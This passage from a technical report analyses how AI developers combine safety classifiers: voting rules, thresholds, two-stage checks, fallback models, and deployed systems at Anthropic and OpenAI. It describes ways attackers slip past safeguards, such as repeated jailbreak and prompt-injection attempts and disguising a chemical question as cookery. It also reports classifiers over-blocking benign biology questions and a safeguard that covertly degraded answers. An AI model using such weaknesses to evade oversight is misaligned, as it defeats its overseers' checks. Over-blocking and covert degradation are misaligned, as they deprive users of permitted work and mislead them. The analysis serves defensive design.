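The grouping matters more when some layers are near-copies of each other, even though the system nominally requires two votes in every case. Suppose A and C are the same classifier under two names, and B and D are another. Under 2oo4, either classifier can block a request by itself because its copy always supplies the second vote. This makes the arrangement 1oo2, with a false-block rate of 1.99%. Under General Electric's logic, the two classifiers must agree, so the arrangement is 2oo2. It blocks only 0.01% of benign requests but misses 19% of harmful ones. If the developer instead puts the copies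 in different trip systems, General Electric's logic also becomes 1oo2.

### A separate rule for each harm category

The plant's table suggests that an AI developer could use a different vote for each category of harm. The sources support some of the reasons for doing so, but none tests the idea.

A single threshold does not give the same false-block rate for every category of harm. Kang and colleagues measured how often Amazon's Bedrock guardrail flagged safe examples based on the rules for Californian lawyers. The rate averaged 11.3% across 12 risk categories and ranged from 0% to 23.3%. The figures for individual categories are rough, since they appear to be based on only 15 to 30 examples each.

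Safeguards can also identify the type of harm. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that assigns text to 14 types of harm, partly so that a developer can route each type according to its own policy. *LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025), a version of the *ConceptGuard* paper, also sorts its signals by type of harm but leaves blocking rules for each type to future work.

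The rest of the case is an inference from the expected-cost rule. Suppose 1 in 100 requests about toxic chemicals is harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 requests overall, and the developer considers a missed harm as bad as 1,000 false blocks everywhere. With three independent layers, letting a single flag block a request breaks even when a missed harm is as bad as 108 false blocks for chemical requests and about 11,000 for the rest. The developer should therefore let one flag block chemical requests (1oo3) and require two flags elsewhere (2oo3). The case for 1oo3 would be stronger if the developer considered missed chemical harms worse, and weaker if the layers produced more false flags on chemical questions. Over-refusal tests suggest that layers do flag benign requests more often when those requests look dangerous.

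Separate rules also have drawbacks. If every category's vote can block a request alone, the votes together form a 1ooN rule, like the plant's 16 trip signals. Fourteen 2oo3 votes that each block 0.03% of benign traffic could together block up to 0.42%, or about 42,000 requests a day. If the system assigns a request to the wrong category, it also applies the wrong rule, so an attacker might present a chemical question as a cookery question to face the more lenient vote.

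### Comparing votes at retuned thresholds

So far, each layer's error rates have stayed the same under every voting rule. But the developer can also change a layer's threshold, and lowering it catches more harmful requests but flags more benign ones. A comparison of voting rules is fair only if the developer has chosen the best thresholds for each rule.

As a simple model, suppose a layer's scores for benign requests follow a bell curve, and its scores for harmful requests follow another with the same spread, centred 3.6 standard deviations higher. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the benign average blocks 1% of benign requests and misses 10% of harmful ones, as in the running example. The table shows the results when the developer adjusts the thresholds of independent layers so that each system blocks 1% of benign requests.

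| Rule | False flags per layer | Misses per layer | False blocks by the system | Missed harms by the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 1% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 1oo2 | 0.5% | 15.1% | 1% | 2.3% |
| 2oo2 | 10% | 1% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 1oo3 | 0.33% | 18.5% | 1% | 0.63% |
| 2oo3 | 5.9% | 2.0% | 1% | 0.12% |
| 3oo3 | 21.5% | 0.24% | 1% | 0.72% |

At the original thresholds, 1oo2 missed 1% of harmful requests and 2oo2 missed 19%. After retuning, 2oo2 misses slightly fewer than 1oo2. Its layers now flag ten times as many benign requests as before, but they rarely flag the same ones. A vote that requires agreement is therefore lenient only if the developer leaves the thresholds unchanged. In this model, 2oo3 is still clearly the best of the three-layer votes, but real scores rarely follow bell curves, and errors shared between layers would narrow the gaps between votes.

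*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) compares two common ways of setting a threshold. One is to choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, the share of harmful requests caught minus the share of benign requests blocked. This minimises the sum of the two error rates, which is the same as applying the expected-cost rule with a missed harm weighted (1 − b)/b times as heavily as a false block, where b is the base rate of harmful requests. On a test set in which half the prompts are harmful, a missed harm counts the same as one false block. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same threshold implies that a missed harm is as bad as nearly 10,000 false blocks.

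The other, pessimistic method lowers the threshold to the lowest score of any harmful example in the evaluation set, so that the classifier misses none of them. Kezins and colleagues modelled the region where each of three classifiers internally represents toxic text, and calculated how much of that region the classifier would reliably flag. For the classifier based on BERT, an older language model, the share rose from 55% at the threshold from Youden's J to 100% at the pessimistic one. The GPT-2 classifier stayed at about 90% and the Llama classifier at about 80%. Changing a threshold can therefore greatly affect how much one layer flags but have little effect on another, so a developer has to retune each layer separately.

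A threshold tuned on one kind of traffic may also fail on another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set four of their seven layers so that each blocked 1% of 805 general instructions, but found that this rate did not hold on other collections of benign prompts. The developer should choose thresholds on a sample of the service's own traffic and measure the final error rates on a separate sample, because thresholds will look better on the cases they were fitted to than on others.

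### The likelihood-ratio rule

Counting flags is a special case of a more general method. The likelihood ratio of a pattern of votes is how many times more common the pattern is among harmful requests than among benign ones. The rule is to block a request if:

likelihood ratio > (1 − b)/b ÷ price

In the running example, a flag from one layer is 90 times more common among harmful requests (90% against 1%). A pass is about ten times less common among them (10% against 99%). If the layers err independently, the ratios multiply:

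| Votes from three layers | Likelihood ratio | Block if the price exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Three flags | 729,000 | 0.014 |
| Two flags, one pass | 818 | 12 |
| One flag, two passes | 0.92 | about 11,000 |
| Three passes | 0.001 | about 10 million |

The break-even points for 2oo3 arise because one flag and two passes almost cancel out. A request with a single flag is therefore about as likely to be harmful as one that no layer has examined.

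*Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) states that a likelihood-ratio test is optimal both for minimising expected loss and for the Neyman–Pearson aim of missing as little as possible while keeping false alarms below a set limit. A developer that would rather limit false blocks than assign a loss to each kind of error can therefore use the same test and choose its cutoff to meet that limit.

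### Weighted votes

If the layers differ in quality, a simple count no longer puts the vote patterns in the right order. Chair and Varshney worked out the best rule for this case. Each vote adds a number to a total, and the system blocks when the total passes a cutoff. With m and f as the layer's rates of misses and false flags, the numbers are:

- for a flag: log((1 − m)/f)
- for a pass: log(m/(1 − f)), which is negative for any useful layer

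The total is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A layer's weight in the vote is the difference between its two numbers, log((1 − m)(1 − f)/(m·f)). When m and f are equal, this is twice the weight that Shapley and Grofman gave, but doubling every weight and the cutoff does not change the result of the vote.

A flag from the good layer in the running example adds 4.5 to the score, and a pass subtracts 2.3. For each of the two weaker layers, which miss 30% of harmful requests and falsely flag 5% of harmless ones, the numbers are 2.6 and 1.2. If a missed harm is as bad as 2,000 false blocks, the cutoff is about 1.6. A flag from the good layer is then enough to block a request even if both weaker layers pass it, since 4.5 − 1.2 − 1.2 is 2.1. If the good layer passes the request, the weighted vote blocks it only when both weaker layers flag it. No MooN rule can express this combination.

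| Rule | Missed harms per day | False blocks per day | Daily cost, in false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good layer alone | 100 | about 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 2oo3 | 132 | about 34,500 | about 298,000 |
| 1oo3 | 9 | about 1,065,000 | about 1,083,000 |
| Weighted vote | 51 | about 125,000 | about 227,000 |

The method needs more information than a count does. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) lists what it needs as every detector's error rates, the base rate and the costs. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) notes that engineers widely use counting because it is simple and requires no knowledge of the system. An AI developer can estimate false flags from ordinary traffic, but its estimate of misses depends on which harmful requests it thought to test.

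Correlation is a more serious obstacle. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, a survey of these methods by Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), states that the Chair–Varshney rule is optimal only for fixed votes that are independent among harmful cases and among benign ones, with known probabilities. If the layers share errors, the rule counts the same evidence several times. If half of each layer's errors are shared in the running example, three flags have a likelihood ratio of about 160 instead of 729,000, because a shared cause often makes all three layers flag a benign request together. Two flags and a pass have a ratio of about 1,800, since the pass rules out the shared cause. At a price of 30, the best rule would therefore block requests with two flags but let through those with three.

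That odd result depends on the assumption that a shared cause always affects every layer. But it shows that neither a count nor a weighted sum is necessarily optimal when errors are correlated. The remedy is to calculate the likelihood ratio for each pattern of votes directly from the joint test, by dividing its frequency among the harmful cases by its frequency among the benign ones. Three layers produce only eight patterns, but ten produce 1,024, most of which would be too rare to measure.

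### Adding scores instead of counting votes

Even the best weighted vote uses only the layers' verdicts and ignores their scores. Suppose two independent layers follow the bell-curve model, with thresholds at 2.33, and either can block. A request that scores 2.2 on both layers gets through, although that pair of scores is 17 times more common among harmful requests than among benign ones. A request that scores 2.4 on one layer and 0 on the other is blocked, although that pair is 78 times more common among benign requests. Adding the scores gives 4.4 and 2.4, which correctly ranks the first request as more likely to be harmful.

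Applying a single threshold to the sum of the layers' scores can miss far fewer harmful requests than a vote. At a false-block rate of 1%, the better two-layer vote in the threshold table misses 2.0% of harmful requests, while the sum misses 0.28%. With three layers, the best vote misses 0.12% and the sum about 0.004%.

Correlation removes much of this advantage. If the two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each group of requests, adding them is still the best way to combine the scores, but the system misses 3.3% of harmful requests. A developer that assumed the scores were independent when setting the threshold would block 2.9% of benign requests instead of 1%.

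The scores also have to be comparable before they are added. A score of 0.9 may be rare and alarming from one classifier and routine from another. The likelihood-ratio rule solves this in principle by converting each score into the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. But according to *Quantized Fusion Rules for Energy-Based Distributed Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2015), the optimal way to combine sensor readings requires knowing the signal's energy in advance, which is impossible in practice. The paper proposes approximations that give less noisy sensors more weight. AI developers have a similar problem because they do not know how highly their classifiers will score future harmful requests.

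As a compromise, each layer can report a few levels instead of two. Abdelkader and colleagues describe this for sensors with too few resources to send exact readings. Some guard models already do something similar. For example, Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe.

### Two experiments with combination rules

Few guardrail studies vary the combination rule while keeping the detectors the same. Aswal and Hudelot did so with their 134 signals from a small Llama model. They sampled 250 harmful prompts from a public dataset, had GPT-4.1 write 250 safe ones, and then rephrased the prompts as disguised, indirect questions. For each rule, they searched for the settings that gave the largest gap between the shares of harmful and safe prompts blocked (Youden's J). A signal fired when it rose above a threshold, given here in standard deviations above the signal's average.

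| Rule for blocking | Signal threshold | Jailbreaks blocked | Safe prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 134 signals fire | 95th percentile | 0% | 0% |
| Any signal fires | 3.5 | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least 8 signals fire | 3.0 | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| At least 8 signals fire on the same token | 2.5 | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| At least 10 firings in total | 3.0 | 70.0% | 23.6% |

Of the first four rules, one blocks nothing. The other three follow the threshold model's pattern, in which a stricter vote has a lower best threshold. Requiring eight signals on the same token (a word or part of a word) resembles the plant's requirement that two low-flow readings come from the same loop. It catches 4 percentage points fewer jailbreaks than requiring eight signals anywhere in the prompt, but roughly halves the false blocks. At the running example's base rate, counting signals anywhere would be better only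 if one missed harm were worse than about 49,000 false blocks.

The guard model Llama Guard 3 caught 39.2% of the jailbreaks and blocked none of the safe prompts. By the expected-cost rule, it is better than the same-token vote if a missed harm counts as less than about 5,500 false blocks. None of the symbolic rules is usable on general traffic in its current form, since even the best would block more than two million benign requests a day.

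The second experiment tested GLiGuard, a classifier by Zaratiana and colleagues. In one pass, it outputs a verdict of safe or unsafe, a list of harm categories and a list of jailbreak strategies. The researchers tested letting a category or a strategy override a verdict of safe, which makes the system a 1ooN rule. They scored each version by F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct.

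| What can flag a prompt | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | OpenAI Moderation | Average of five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety verdict only | 93.4 | 95.8 | 73.0 | 87.0 |
| Verdict or harm category | 97.7 | 99.0 | 69.0 | 87.7 |
| Verdict or jailbreak strategy | 95.6 | 98.5 | 70.3 | 87.2 |
| Any of the three | 98.7 | 99.3 | 66.9 | 87.3 |

Extra vetoes helped on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, where most prompts are clearly harmful and few could be blocked by mistake. On the OpenAI set, which contains more borderline prompts, each added veto lowered the score. The researchers chose the verdict plus the harm categories because that combination had the best average. But the average depends on the mix of test sets, and real traffic contains a far smaller share of harmful prompts than any of them. For the model's answers, adding the harm categories left the average unchanged at 82.7,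 with a gain on HarmBench and small losses on the other three sets.

Zaratiana and colleagues kept the thresholds for categories and strategies at 0.5 throughout. A version in which any of the three outputs can flag a prompt might do better with higher thresholds, so the experiment does not show whether the jailbreak signal is redundant or just too sensitive at 0.5. All three outputs also come from the same encoder reading the same text, so they probably miss many of the same prompts.

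## Two-stage checks and responses short of a block

Running several large classifiers on every request takes a lot of compute. A two-stage check avoids most of that compute by running a lightweight first layer on everything and a more accurate second layer only on what the first one flags. Both Anthropic and OpenAI use two-stage checks on their 2026 models. False flags do less harm when the response is milder than a block, such as Anthropic's fallback to an older model.

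### The error rates of a two-stage check

The first layer scores every request. Requests that score below the threshold go through with no further check. If a request scores above it, the second layer examines the request and determines whether to block it. The system therefore blocks a request only if both layers flag it, as under 2oo2. It misses every harmful request that the first layer passes, however good the second layer is.

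Let f₁ and m₁ be the first layer's rates of false flags and misses. The second layer's rates should describe only the requests that reach it. Among the requests that the first layer has flagged, let f₂* be the share of benign ones that the second layer also flags, and m₂* the share of harmful ones that it misses. Then:

false-block rate = f₁ × f₂*

missed-harm rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂*

The starred rates can differ greatly from the second layer's rates on all traffic. For example, if both layers react to the word "toxin", the benign requests that reach the second layer are the ones it is most likely to wrongly flag.

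Suppose the first layer flags 10% of benign requests and misses 1% of harmful ones, while the second layer, if it saw all traffic, would flag 1% and miss 10%. If their errors are independent, the system blocks 0.1% of benign requests and misses 10.9% of harmful ones. If the first layer flags every benign request that the second would flag, f₂* is 10%, and the system blocks 1% of benign requests, as many as the second layer would block alone. Moving from independent errors to this full overlap raises false blocks tenfold, but missed harms stay between 10% and 11% at any degree of overlap. A developer who knows only the second layer's rates on all traffic can therefore predict missed harms well but can hardly predict false blocks.

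### Why the first threshold has to be low

Suppose the second layer misses 5% of harmful requests and flags 1% of benign ones. The first layer follows the bell-curve model used earlier to compare thresholds and takes a tenth as much computation as the second. Assuming the layers' errors are independent, the table shows how the first layer's threshold affects the running example of 10 million requests a day.

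| Benign requests the first layer flags | Harmful requests it misses | Missed harms per day | False blocks per day | Computation (second layer on everything = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 145 | about 1,000 | 11% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 74 | about 5,000 | 15% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 60 | about 10,000 | 20% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 53 | about 20,000 | 30% |
| No first layer | – | 50 | about 100,000 | 100% |

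A false-flag rate of 1% would be normal for a layer that blocks requests by itself, but here it lets 100 harmful requests a day through without reaching the second layer. Raising the rate to 5% adds about 56 false blocks for each additional harm caught. That figure rises to about 350 for the step from 5% to 10%, about 1,400 for the step to 20%, and about 29,000 for removing the first layer altogether. Most of the first layer's false flags only trigger the second layer, so a developer can set the first threshold by the computing budget and use the second to control false blocks.

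The second threshold can then be lower too. If 10% of benign requests reach the second layer, it can flag 10% of those and the system will still block only 1% of benign traffic. In the bell-curve model, a second layer set this way misses only about 0.4% of the harmful requests that reach it, and the whole system misses 14 a day. Used alone, the second layer would miss 50 at the same false-block rate and use five times the computation. The gain would be smaller if the layers shared errors.

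### What the second stage costs to run

The average compute per request is the first classifier's compute plus the second classifier's compute multiplied by the share of traffic the first one flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives figures for Anthropic's first two-stage version, in which the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and flagged about 10% of traffic. The average is therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and about a third of the compute needed to run both on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, matching the share the paper reports.

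Any further reduction in computation therefore had to come from the first stage. Anthropic replaced the first classifier with a probe, which reuses activations that the main model has already computed while generating text. The paper estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Because the first stage now adds almost no computation and flags 5.5% of traffic, the total falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1% of the main model's.

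Delay falls in the same way, because only flagged requests go through the second layer. If the language model judge in Yang's AgentTrust checked only 5.5% of actions, an agent taking 200 actions would wait about 16 seconds in total instead of almost five minutes.

### Deployed designs

The table compares five designs. In each of them, the main model can also refuse without any classifier objecting.

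| Safeguard | Order of checks | Whose objection is enough | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Input classifier, then output classifier | Either classifier | Block |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | Probe on everything, then a classifier on what it flags | Neither alone: a weighted sum of both scores decides | Block |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology and cyber misuse | Several topic classifiers, then a reasoning model on what any of them flags | The reasoning model, once a topic classifier has flagged the content | Block |
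| Claude Fable 5.1, cyber misuse | Probe on everything, then a classifier on what it flags | Neither alone: the classifier decides in combination with the probe's verdict | Opus 4.8 answers on most interfaces |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Classifiers for each subject | The classifier for one subject | An older model answers, or a block |

**Anthropic's weapons classifiers.** The original paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), measured the 0.38-point rise in refusals on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai Free and Pro users. The two classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. Anthropic later replaced them with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request, and then built the two-stage versions. The next table compares all four systems, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A serious break is an attack that gets answers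 to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computation (original design = 100) | Serious breaks per 1,000 attack queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 (13 breaks) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 150 | 0.0089 (2 breaks) | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 (5 breaks) | 0.036% |
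| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 (1 break) | 0.050% |

The evidence that computation was saved is much stronger than the evidence that security improved. The last system's break rate is based on one break in about 198,000 queries. The 95% interval for that count extends to about 5.6 breaks, or 0.028 per thousand queries, which is higher than the original design's rate. Anthropic also changed the test questions and the testers' rewards between systems.

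Anthropic ran the last system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At 10 million requests a day, the classifier would check 550,000 and the system would refuse 5,000. Some of the flags were presumably correct, so the false-block rate on this traffic was at most about 0.05%, and f₂* was below 1%.

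Most of the drop in refusals that Anthropic cites, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, came from something other than the two stages. The table's version of the original design refused only 0.073%, after Anthropic had set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

Missed harms on real traffic are harder to estimate, because people would have to search for harmful requests in the 94.5% of traffic that the probe passes. The closest substitute is a set of about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to obtain weapons information. When the probe was the only safeguard and was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Adding a classifier's score to the probe's worked better than using either alone or combining two classifiers, whose scores were more closely correlated. Anthropic chose the weights for the scores on the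 same exchanges it used to report these results, so the gain may be smaller on new attacks.

In the production system, the probe's score has a weight of 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45, so a high probe score can outweigh a low classifier score. The system's description gives neither the threshold for calling the classifier nor the cutoff for refusing.

According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards use a probe to detect anything related to cybersecurity, then a classifier to separate attacks from ordinary security work. This division allows a low first threshold, since recognising the subject is easier than recognising the intent. Anthropic reports that the classifiers reached the top of its own test of harmful cyber requests, so it can no longer use the test to find which harms they miss. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions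 and 100 dual-use questions (those with both defensive and offensive uses). The attacker obtained useful information on two, both dual-use. The card also compares blocked defensive sessions, but readers cannot calculate a false-block rate for all traffic from that comparison.

**Astra's misuse monitors.** OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two steps as the GPT-5 biology screen, but the first step has several topic classifiers, some of which read the model's internal activations. If any of them flags a message, a reasoning model decides whether to block the response. With two topic classifiers A and B and a reasoning model C, the rule is (A or B) and C. Adding a topic classifier lowers the first step's miss rate, and its false flags mostly just cause extra runs of the reasoning model.

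For higher-risk uses, the activation classifiers can also pause the text being sent to the user while a separate check examines it. If the content proves harmless, the text resumes, and the false flag delays the user only briefly.

OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that their errors are less correlated. Separate training removes one shared cause of error, but some requests may still be hard for both. On OpenAI's tests, Astra alone responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology requests and refused 2.2% of benign ones. The figures for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were 94.3% and 1.1%.

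SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra in a configuration with safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of benign requests, compared with 1%. If 1 in 100 biology requests is harmful, Astra would block about 22 more benign requests than GPT-5.6 Sol for each additional harmful request it refuses. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, it would block about 2,200 more. By the expected-cost rule, Astra's refusal rates are preferable only if one more correct refusal outweighs that many false blocks.

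The answers that got through varied in how dangerous they were, so the remaining 17.1% is not a rate of serious missed harm. OpenAI's description of the monitors does not give the share of traffic that reaches the reasoner, so outsiders cannot calculate the cost or f₂* as they can for Anthropic's system.

### Responses between answering and blocking

Unlike a reactor protection system, an AI system has several options between doing nothing and stopping completely. It can fall back to an older model, hold an agent's action for review, answer without the dangerous details, or ask the user for proof of identity and purpose.

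OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour on Astra checks the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions. If it detects a potentially severe problem, it can pause the conversation. In some products, the user can then read an explanation and decide whether to continue. The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so it doesn't delay ordinary work. However, OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can happen before the pause.

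Verification can make a large difference to people with legitimate work. OpenAI tested Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a vulnerability is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, an access level for verified defenders. Verified access still has limits, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of advanced cyber tasks. OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts that it considers higher risk based on their history.

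### One flag for a fallback, two for a block

Suppose two independent layers from the running example judge every request, and each misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 1% of benign ones. The system blocks a request if both layers flag it, and has a less capable model answer if only one does.

Both layers flag 810 of the day's 1,000 harmful requests, only one layer flags 180, and neither flags 10. Among benign requests, both flag about 1,000 and only one flags about 198,000. If the fallback prevents 80% of the harm and burdens a benign user a tenth as much as a block, the 180 harmful requests do as much harm as 36 missed ones, and the 198,000 benign requests create as much burden as 19,800 false blocks. In the last column, a missed harm counts as 1,000 false blocks.

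| Rule | Remaining harm, in missed requests | Cost to benign users, in false blocks | Total daily cost, in false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag blocks (1oo2) | 10 | about 199,000 | about 209,000 |
| Two flags block (2oo2) | 190 | about 1,000 | about 191,000 |
| One flag falls back, two block | 46 | about 21,000 | about 67,000 |

The graded rule costs about a third as much as the better of the two simple votes. If half of each error is shared, it costs about 132,000, compared with 198,000 for 2oo2. The advantage shrinks because the layers then disagree less often, so fewer requests receive the milder response.

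More generally, let g be the share of harm that the milder response prevents, and u its cost to a benign user as a share of a block's cost. If there are R benign requests for every harmful one among those with a single flag, the milder response is the best choice for them when the price of a missed harm is between:

(u/g) × R and ((1 − u)/(1 − g)) × R

In the example, R is about 1,100, so the range runs from about 140 to 4,950. Below this range, the system should let single flags through, and above it, block them. The range exists whenever g is larger than u, so a milder response is useful for some values as long as it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit to legitimate users.

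Human review has a low u if it is quick, but it does not scale to this many flags. At one minute each, 198,000 reviews a day would take 3,300 hours. A developer can use human review for rare, consequential actions by agents, but hardly for every flag in a chat service.

### Complaints about fallback, and what Anthropic changed

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a very broad biology classifier. Silicon Canals reported that the classifier sent routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, prions and cancer to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked in this way, and says the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

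By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe exempt benign uses in more detail and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier generally still triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but the announcement doesn't include a missed-harm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop in fallbacks came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more misses.

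Cyber safeguards drew complaints too. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). This is one supplier's account, but it is direct evidence that false flags can push customers towards other models even when their requests are still answered. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes part of the fall to the looser policy on vulnerability searches.

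Another of Fable 5's safeguards gave users worse answers to requests about developing frontier AI models, without telling them. Silicon Canals reported that Anthropic had disclosed this only in the 319-page system card, *Claude Fable 5*. According to the card's change log, Anthropic replaced this safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model. Secretly giving worse answers is a poor way to reduce the harm from false flags, because affected users may rely on those answers and have no reason to report a mistake.

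With Opus 5.5, the response to a flagged request depends on its subject. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, cyber requests go to Opus 4.8, while requests about biology or frontier model development go to Opus 5. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's private reasoning outright. Users see a notice when the model changes, and they can choose to have the conversation pause instead. The page doesn't give catch or false-block rates or specify whether the classifiers run in two stages.

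The page also shows that a fallback can weaken more than one answer, because the conversation stays with the older model until the user switches back, and the same passage may then trigger the classifier again. The classifiers read files and search results as well as the user's words, so a document the user did not write can cause the switch. Programmers who use Claude through its API have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops.

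### Does a milder response leave too much harm?

A less capable fallback model can still help an attacker. For cyber misuse, Anthropic argues that Fable 5.1 offers attackers nothing extra, because it performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks once the classifiers have redirected the requests. This is a good argument as long as attackers can use Opus 4.8 anyway, but whatever harm Opus 4.8 allows is still possible. The older model may also behave worse in other ways. In about 720 simulated investigations with the fallbacks switched on, Anthropic found small regressions on several measures of alignment, because the fallback models were less well aligned than Fable 5.1.

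Defenders of milder responses can reply that a less disruptive response allows a lower threshold, so the system catches more harmful requests. Whether this makes up for the harm that the milder response fails to prevent depends on how the developer uses the lower threshold. The table again covers a single layer in the bell-curve model, and it keeps the assumption that a fallback prevents 80% of the harm and is a tenth as disruptive as a block. The high threshold flags 1% of benign requests and misses 10% of harmful ones, while the low threshold flags 10% and misses 1%.

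| Response | Remaining harm per day, in missed requests | Cost to benign users per day, in false blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Block above the high threshold | 100 | about 100,000 |
| Fall back above the low threshold | 208 | about 100,000 |
| Fall back above the low threshold, block above the high one | 28 | about 190,000 |
| Block above the low threshold | 10 | about 1,000,000 |

Replacing the block with a fallback doubles the harm, even though the layer now catches 99% of harmful requests. To break even, the fallback would have to prevent about 91% of the harm. Keeping the block for high scores and adding a fallback for the scores just below them works much better. It prevents 72 harms a day, with about 1,250 false blocks for each harm prevented. Blocking those middle scores too would prevent only 18 more, with about 45,000 false blocks for each.

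The 80% figure is an assumption, and the right value will vary by type of harm. A developer can estimate it by sending flagged harmful requests to the fallback model and having experts grade how much its answers would help an attacker compared with the main model's.

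## Voting when someone is trying to cause the error

The error rates so far are averages over a fixed set of requests. An attacker can reword a blocked request and send it again, and only one version has to get through. Some attackers want the opposite error and plant text that makes the safeguards block someone else's legitimate work.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability m, independently of the others, then:

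chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

The table applies this to the running example with independent layers.

| Rule | Missed-harm rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 2oo3 | 2.8% | 25% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 1oo2 | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 2oo4 | 0.37% | 4% | 31% | 98% |
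| 1oo3 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If the layers share half of their errors, even 1oo3 misses 5% of harmful requests, and 100 attempts succeed with a probability above 99%.

An attacker can succeed through repeated attempts alone. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that made 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful goals, without prompts designed to get around the model's refusals. In an informal manual check, about 42% of the goals had at least one success. The paper concludes that a safety guarantee should state the cumulative chance of failure over repeated use.

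### When attempts are not independent

Published tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, often report results for both a single attempt and many attempts. The table compares three sets of figures for Anthropic's models with the formula. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat.

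| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | nearly 100% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success in every row, because some attacks work far more often than others. Suppose half of all harmful requests get through 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts at a randomly chosen request succeeds is only 43%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this pattern in repeated jailbreaks. For any one prompt, the chance that every attempt fails fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but averaged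 over prompts, that chance usually fell much more slowly.

This is little comfort to the developer, because an attacker need not choose requests at random. In the example, an attacker who finds the weaker half has an 87% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. The success rate also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that the attack on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but its success rate reached 57.1% in the graphical interface, even with safeguards on.

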